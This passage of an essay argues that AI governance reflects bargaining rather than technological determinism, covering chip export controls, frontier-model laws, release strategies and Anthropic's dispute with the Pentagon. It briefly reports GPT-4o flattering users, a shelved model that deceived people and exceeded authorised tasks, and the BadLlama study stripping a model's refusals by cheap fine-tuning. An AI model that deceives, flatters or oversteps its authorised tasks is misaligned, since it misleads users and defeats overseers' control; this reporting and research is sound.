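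The most important omission is the offers that a company turned down, because contractual choice depends on having workable alternatives. Lawsuits occasionally reveal these offers. Emails from September 2016, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing power for $10 million and wanted it to promote Azure. Musk, who then helped to run OpenAI, objected. Microsoft settled for a $50 million agreement that didn't require OpenAI to promote anything and let either side leave at any time. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that Amazon had been difficult about its terms. OpenAI therefore had two possible suppliers three years before it accepted Azure as its only cloud, and it had persuaded Microsoft to drop a condition it disliked.

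## Government rules on chips and frontier developers

OpenAI got better terms from Microsoft once it had other suppliers. A Chinese developer has fewer options, because American law governs who may buy Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them. The United States has revised these rules repeatedly since 2022. If technology determined the rules, each revision should follow a change in the chips.

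### Rules that changed the chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals, but a few weeks before the licence requirement, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country now needed as large a lead as possible.

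The rule covered both Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020, and its much faster successor, the H100, which was just reaching customers. A determinist can point to the H100's arrival, but that cannot fully explain a rule that also covered the older chip.

BIS scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100's connection ran at exactly 600, so BIS had in effect set the thresholds to fit an existing product.

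Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It kept the chips' arithmetic speed but cut the speed of their connection to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by dropping the connection test and considering performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, below one of the new limits of 2,400.

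Export rules and chip design influenced each other. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 US export rule, and the US government tightened the rule in 2023 to cover such chips.

### The diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen partner countries could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries could buy them for approved data centres, but with a cap on the total computing power each company could send to each country. China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused licences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

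On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule. The chips had not changed since the rule was issued. DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model in January, but people cited it both as a reason to tighten the controls and as proof that they did not work. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia and Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi state-backed company. The rule would have counted such sales towards a cap. A change of government and a wish to make deals explain the timing better than any technical event.

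BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that nobody had enforced it. For the year and a half before the repeal, the written regulations did not reliably show what companies could do.

### Licences for particular chips

The later changes are a better test, because several of them concern chips that Nvidia had already been selling for a year or more.

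| Date | Change in American rules | Score of the chip | What had changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 need a licence | 4,992 and about 15,800 | The H100 was new; the A100 was two years old |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 need one too | 4,992 and about 15,800 | Nvidia had designed both to escape the first rule |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | 2,368 | A new government and a tariff war; same chip |
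| August 2025 | BIS licenses the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds | 2,368 | Tariff talks and lobbying; same chip |
| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 sales case by case, with a 25% payment | About 15,800 | A summit between Trump and Xi Jinping; newer chips on sale |

The US government restricted the H20 and then licensed it within four months, without any change in what the chip could do. China could lawfully buy a chip with a performance score of about 15,800 in 2023, only chips with far lower scores in 2024 and 2025, and a chip with about the 2023 score again in 2026, so the permitted scores do not follow a technical trend either.

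Technology explains part of the H200 decision. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had replaced the H200 at the frontier, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said the talks with Xi did not cover the most advanced of them. After October 2022, every AI chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China was either weakened or no longer the newest. This suggests that Washington kept wanting a lead, but not that it had to want one of any particular size. Even the January rule's ceiling, a score of 21,000, appears to fit particular products, since it narrowly admits AMD's competing MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

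Law also affected the terms. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute forbids BIS to charge for licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both as possible objections to the government's 15% share of H20 sales. For the H200, the government chose instead to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff before going on to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The detour turns a payment for permission to export into a tax on imports, and it makes little engineering or logistical sense otherwise.

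In one case, the United States and China almost openly traded relief from export controls. In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Each government controlled something that the other's industries needed, so both could practise hold-up. Unlike Williamson's business partners, the two governments had not created this mutual dependence as a safeguard, and each was trying to escape it.

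### China declines the chips

Chinese officials had long used Chinese law to influence Nvidia's sales. In 2020 they approved its purchase of another company on condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its chips. In September 2025 the competition regulator announced that Nvidia had violated those terms. Nvidia was therefore under pressure in China to supply chips it could not legally export from America.

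In 2026 Beijing became stricter than Washington about sales of American AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals came within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), and some were for companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's armed forces. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) found that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports. An earlier report suggested that Chinese officials would admit fewer than 200,000. The figures may cover different chips, but Washington seems to have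 approved over four times as many as Beijing would accept.

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter.

Chinese companies still wanted H200s. By the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Officials wanted companies to use H200s only for training and to run their models on Chinese processors. That is costly in the short term, but a country that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia would be exposed to hold-up by Washington. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service had suggested another motive, that China might be using security complaints about the H20 to press for better chips. Either way, the chips stayed in a warehouse for political reasons, although they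 were available, useful and lawful to export.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for sites in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

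The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. The same chips could be used for exempt or restricted purposes, so BIS has distinguished between uses, much as British law did with cloning.

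The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November and exempts customers whose ultimate parent company is American if the exporter reports the sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A Malaysian company that builds a data centre now needs a licence for the same chips that an American company nearby can import without one. The rule gives American owners an advantage, as Coase's sales tax did for large firms.

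Chips could be rented over a network throughout this period. The diffusion rule would have restricted such rentals, so the Trump administration restored in 2026 part of what it had abandoned in 2025. A determinist could argue that this return was inevitable, because a control on where chips are located cannot work for long if people can use them from elsewhere. That is a good argument for technological constraint, but it does not explain the eighteen-month gap or why the 2026 rule appeared during a political scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed.

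The rule's drafting suggests that officials were also bargaining with one another. BIS normally drafts such rules itself, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI.) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action for months.

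### Duties on developers

Chip controls restrict who can get chips. Other laws apply to companies that have used them to train a powerful model. Most of these laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties and maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fine: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
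| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue over $500m | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Fine: $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue over $500m | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fine: $1m for a first violation | January 2027 |
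| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

The thresholds have a technical rationale because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, computation is easy to count and a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But nobody has found that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The American figure first appeared in Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. California's legislature put it in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and it later appeared in the diffusion rule and the state laws. Legislators and regulators seem to have copied the figure rather than arrived at it independently.

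Which models the rules cover depends heavily on where the threshold is set. GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold and below the American one. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well but took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts it below both. California also counts later rounds of training, so its total for GPT-5 could be higher than the estimate. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. These provisions are necessary because computation is an imprecise measure of capability, and it will become less precise as training becomes more efficient.

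The duties differ more than the triggers. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. California's revenue test has no technical basis either. Two companies could train identical models with identical chips, and only the one with revenue above the threshold would have to publish a safety framework there. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small companies and universities, which is a reasonable aim, but a rule based purely on danger would not exempt them.

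These laws also show signs of bargaining. In November 2023, when the European law was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. They failed to prevent binding rules but won lighter duties for models below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law. The vetoed Californian bill had included annual audits. SB 53 left them out, but Illinois brought them back in 2026. Audits were evidently workable enough for one state to require them, so their absence elsewhere needs a political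 explanation.

All four laws require developers to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A determinist might attribute this convergence to the technology, but it could also arise from legislators copying one another under pressure from the same companies. China is a useful comparison because its developers have stayed within months of the frontier, while its government is much less exposed to that pressure. Its rules of August 2023 impose duties on services that generate content for the public, and require security assessments and registration for those that could influence public opinion, but set no compute threshold. The technology evidently allows a government to regulate what the public sees while paying little attention to the size of the training run.

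### The White House accord and three bills

The United States still has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

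The accord is closer to a contract than any statute is, because the companies could in principle have refused to sign. Their freedom to refuse is uncertain, since the government licenses Nvidia's exports and buys AI services from several of the others. The accord also lacks the penalties that made promises effective in the model by Han and colleagues. Seven companies made similar voluntary promises to Biden in July 2023, including outside testing of their models. Two presidents with very different views on regulation used much the same instrument, perhaps because neither needed a vote in Congress to use it.

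Members of Congress have proposed stronger arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Beyond that, they diverge:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
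- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

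These proposals respond to the same models at the same time, so technology cannot explain the differences between them. They are weaker evidence about which rules would last. A bill is easy to write, and a determinist can reasonably wait to see whether any country passes a law that slows its developers and keeps it in force while rivals continue. Choosing the Commerce Department may also matter more than it appears, given how long that department resisted the rule on renting chips.

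### A limit measured by prediction

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

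Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the N tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means it is on average as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. An agreement could forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity on a chosen body of text.

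A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold when developers find ways to train models with less computation. Their models can improve while staying under the compute threshold, but the perplexity limit still applies if they get better at prediction.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would change how developers make models more capable, much as the 2022 export rule changed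 how Nvidia designed its chips.

Kaplan's objections are technical, and some measures are worse than others, but measurement cannot determine how much gaming to tolerate, which text to use or where to set the limit. Each company also has reason to prefer a measure that makes its own methods look safe, although nothing in the exchange proves that either acted on that motive. Microsoft and OpenAI had already had to renegotiate a contract that depended on a technical definition of AGI. Competitors will probably find agreement harder because, unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, they do not share the gains from a deal.

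### What competitors may lawfully agree

If the developers agreed on a limit, a court might forbid it. American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve a product more slowly could be such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

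The allegation may fail, because the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and companies can publicly express similar opinions without one. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies eventually win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

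Encouragement from the White House is not a reliable defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol, although the companies said that government officials had known about the purchases and approved of them. The court held that such approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress.

The Sherman Act of 1890 may be part of the reason rival developers fail to agree to slow down, so their failure does not by itself show that competition makes restraint impossible. Congress can change the law and has made exceptions before. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An exemption for AI would have dangers, since companies allowed to agree to slow down could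 also use the agreement to keep out new competitors or raise prices.

### Who is able to choose

Maas made the broadest case for choice in *Architectures of Global AI Governance: From Technological Change to Human Choice* (2025). Chesterman reviews its argument in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). Maas rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is either too speculative or too inevitable for today's decisions to matter. He examines which social changes a technology causes, how it disrupts the law, and how overlapping international institutions affect one another. He expects rules on particular capabilities to work better than bans on techniques, because most techniques have both harmless and harmful uses. He declines to offer a single blueprint and sees some value in a fragmented system, because institutions can experiment and learn from one another.

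Chesterman agrees that technology does not dictate the outcome. He objects that Maas writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times, without explaining why the people who hold power would do it. A few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, and most countries have little say even in the international agreements. Of the seven major AI initiatives the United Nations counted in 2024, seven rich countries belonged to all and at least a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman also thinks major international institutions usually come out of a crisis, as the United Nations came out of the Second World War, though he mentions the treaty protecting the ozone layer as a case of swift action.

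This applies the explanation from bargaining power to states. The history of chip controls supports it, but also shows that companies are not always the stronger party. Despite its influence in Washington, Nvidia could not sell the H20 for several months in 2025, and Beijing blocked most of its H200s in 2026. Chesterman accepts that states keep considerable power over strategic goods, and cites the fate of the diffusion rule as evidence that one government can easily abandon a policy begun by another.

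Countries without chips or frontier developers have a much narrower choice. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes what was on offer to them in July 2026. The United Nations opened a global dialogue in Geneva, Xi Jinping presented a new Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that the industry would pay for. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition formed in December 2025, already linked access to chips and minerals to political alignment. That four designs were on offer in the same month is evidence against technological determinism. But a government that needs American chips cannot weigh them equally, and Schoemaker argues that presenting a short list of blocs makes it look as if governments can only choose between them. Some of these governments might get better terms by buying chips or negotiating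 access together, which depends more on their willingness to cooperate than on any change in the technology.

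## How developers release their models

Governments that negotiate for access to AI also depend on what developers are willing to release. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell access through an interface or publish the weights. Each option leaves the developer with a different amount of control.

| Form of release | Example | What the developer can monitor | What it can restrict | Can it withdraw the model? |
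|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | GPT-6.1 Astra | All use, if it watches its own staff and systems | Everything | Yes |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Partners' requests | Who uses the model and for what | Yes |
| Paid interface | Claude Fable 5.1 | Customers' requests, within its privacy terms | Individual requests and accounts | Yes, though customers may object |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Only what passes through its own service | Uses that the licence forbids, if it can find and sue the offender | No |

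In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. Meta could not withdraw its first LLaMA model after the weights leaked. It had given them to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta could only ask websites to take down their copies. Sharing a model with selected partners is therefore much safer if they use it on the developer's machines than if they receive the weights.

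### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages during 2019. When it announced the model in February, it published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published a replica, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

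GPT-2 was no more capable in November than in February, so its capability cannot explain why OpenAI changed how it released the model. The replica supports determinists on a narrower point, that OpenAI could not have kept this capability to itself for long. In 2020 OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with its next model, the much larger GPT-3, which it offered only through an interface. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. Only the second is a technical limit, and it matters less now that two desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, which has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-3.

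### Models that are good at hacking

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it had found that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company gave early access to organisations responsible for widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their flaws first. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations.

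Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users carefully. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation, automatic classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

Some people doubted that safety was the only reason. InfoQ (2026) mentions a Reddit thread in which users compared the decision with GPT-2 and asked whether it was marketing, and a sceptic who suspected that the model might be extremely expensive. A shortage of chips may well have played a part, since Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing power that year. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations that could repair important software over those that would pay the most.

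OpenAI had a comparable model within about a month and released it differently. Recent tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the general public, with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI relaxes some of those refusals for people who do defensive security work, after checking their identity. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses even less, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A month earlier, it had opened a previous security model to thousands of developers, an approach Neowin called the opposite of Anthropic's.

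One major test put Mythos narrowly ahead, so a determinist could reply that the two models were not quite equal. This would matter if the small gap separated a safe model from a dangerous one, but Anthropic's later releases make that unlikely. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable has been on general sale since 1 September, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. These safeguards let Anthropic sell the model widely without offering everyone its full hacking ability.

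By September both companies had a version for the public and a less restricted one for users they had vetted. Technology may partly explain this convergence. A request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a developer that wants to help only the owner has to know who is asking. Moonshot avoided the problem by reducing Kimi's hacking skills before it published the weights.

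OpenAI's later models are even better at hacking. It gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical". In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. Yet OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release in November, while Anthropic had limited the weaker Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

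AISI had switched the safeguards off, so OpenAI did not necessarily give the public everything AISI tested. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model rated "Critical" needs adequate safeguards even during development, but OpenAI may release it if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The rating therefore determines what OpenAI must do before release more than whom it may sell to. How open such a model can be depends on how well the safeguards work, which is partly a technical question, and on the company's non-technical decision about how much remaining risk to accept.

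### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has also held back a model because of how it behaved. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised.

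Competition did not force OpenAI to release the model, although Anthropic had begun selling Fable 5.1 four weeks earlier. But withholding it probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model as well as a cautionary one. The gap was also short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and a company that can skip one version may still be unable to stop releasing models for a year.

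### Who publishes weights, and why

Policies on open weights differ between Chinese and American developers, and also within each country. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their leading models. Alibaba has published many models but kept Qwen3-Max closed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's success. In the United States, Anthropic has kept all its Claude models closed, Google publishes its smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. Nvidia also publishes models, and has a commercial reason to do so because it sells the chips people need to run them.

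The companies' commercial positions explain better than government policy why Moonshot releases its models for download and Anthropic does not. The Chinese and American governments both published AI plans in the summer of 2025 that encouraged open models. Foreign customers may hesitate to send their data to a service in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. A developer that cannot buy enough chips to serve the whole world can also let other companies serve its model. These advantages are larger for Moonshot than for Anthropic, even when their models are equally good.

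If Chinese companies publish their models because they lack chips, the policy is partly a result of American export controls and might change if they had more chips. Shortage cannot be the only reason, since Meta has plenty of chips and still published Muse Spark. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business and helped attract talented people. It would be easier to judge how much chips matter if a Chinese developer gained a large supply of them and then had to decide whether to publish its next model.

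### What a developer can no longer restrict

A developer can publish a closed model later, as Meta did with Muse Spark, but after publishing a model it can close only the successors. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has a reason to wait. Waiting loses much of its value once a rival publishes something equally capable, so one company's decision can narrow the choices of others. After Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, restricting Fable could no longer keep that general level of ability from anyone, although Anthropic could still restrict hacking skills that Kimi lacked.

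Safeguards in a published model are also easy to remove if they consist only of training the model to refuse. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with a little further training, for less than $200. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted attempts to teach them that material with up to 300 million tokens of text. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the prompt. Moonshot's filtering may work similarly, although hacking draws on general programming skills that a developer would not want to remove.

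Governments can still restrict a model after its developer releases the weights, but the restrictions have to apply to people and companies rather than to the file. A government can forbid certain uses, require cloud companies to refuse certain customers or order popular websites to remove copies. Such rules would work far better against large services than against a person with a private copy. Once the weights are open, nobody can recall every copy or reliably monitor how the model is used, but much of ordinary law can still apply.

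### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers of closed models have more power over their customers. In 2026 the US Department of Defense objected to how Anthropic used this power. The department had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 for prototypes of military AI tools. Each contract was worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

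Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to describe most of what followed.

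| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Claude; hours later OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
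| 27 August | A court in California sets aside one of two designations against Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeal court in Washington upholds the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeal court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

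Michael was describing something close to hold-up. A military that has built its systems around one model depends on the supplier for updates, and the supplier could use that to influence military operations. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by storing a copy of the weights, but the copy would soon be out of date. Switching suppliers also takes time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, a few days after the 180 days ended, that the department was still moving its classified work.

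### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to do. It also announced three limits, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. They rule out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in "social credit" systems. Two of these limits are nearly the same as Anthropic's.

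The companies differed mainly in how they proposed to enforce their limits. Anthropic had written them into the contract as prohibitions. OpenAI said it would rely partly on how it delivered the model. It would provide the model only through the cloud, where it could run and update its own safeguards, and never on devices in the field that might control a weapon. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the claimed protection against mass surveillance was misleading at best. The law allows much surveillance that people might consider excessive, so a promise to stay within the law may give OpenAI no ground to object to it.

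Documents released later raised further doubts about the terms. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the department had sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a summary of the affair, adds that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no current contract with OpenAI contained the phrase, which leaves open whether an earlier one did. By September the government had not produced Google's or xAI's contracts for classified work, so outsiders could not compare their terms.

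Even with these gaps, the dispute is unusually close to a controlled comparison. Two companies with frontier models negotiated with the same customer in the same week and got different terms, so the technology did not determine the terms. It also does not explain why the Pentagon accepted one supplier and excluded the other, a question The Decoder raised at the time. If a supplier's ability to change its model is a security risk, OpenAI posed that risk too, since it planned to keep running and updating safeguards during military use.

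### How much choice the sanctions left

At first both sides could walk away. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and a contract worth at most $200 million was small compared with what Anthropic spent on computing power that year. An ordinary customer that disliked Anthropic's terms would have bought elsewhere, but the government also told military contractors to stop working with Anthropic and ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude, so the company lost business unrelated to the disputed uses.

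The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful, partly because they applied different statutes. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like physical equipment. Lin saw no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

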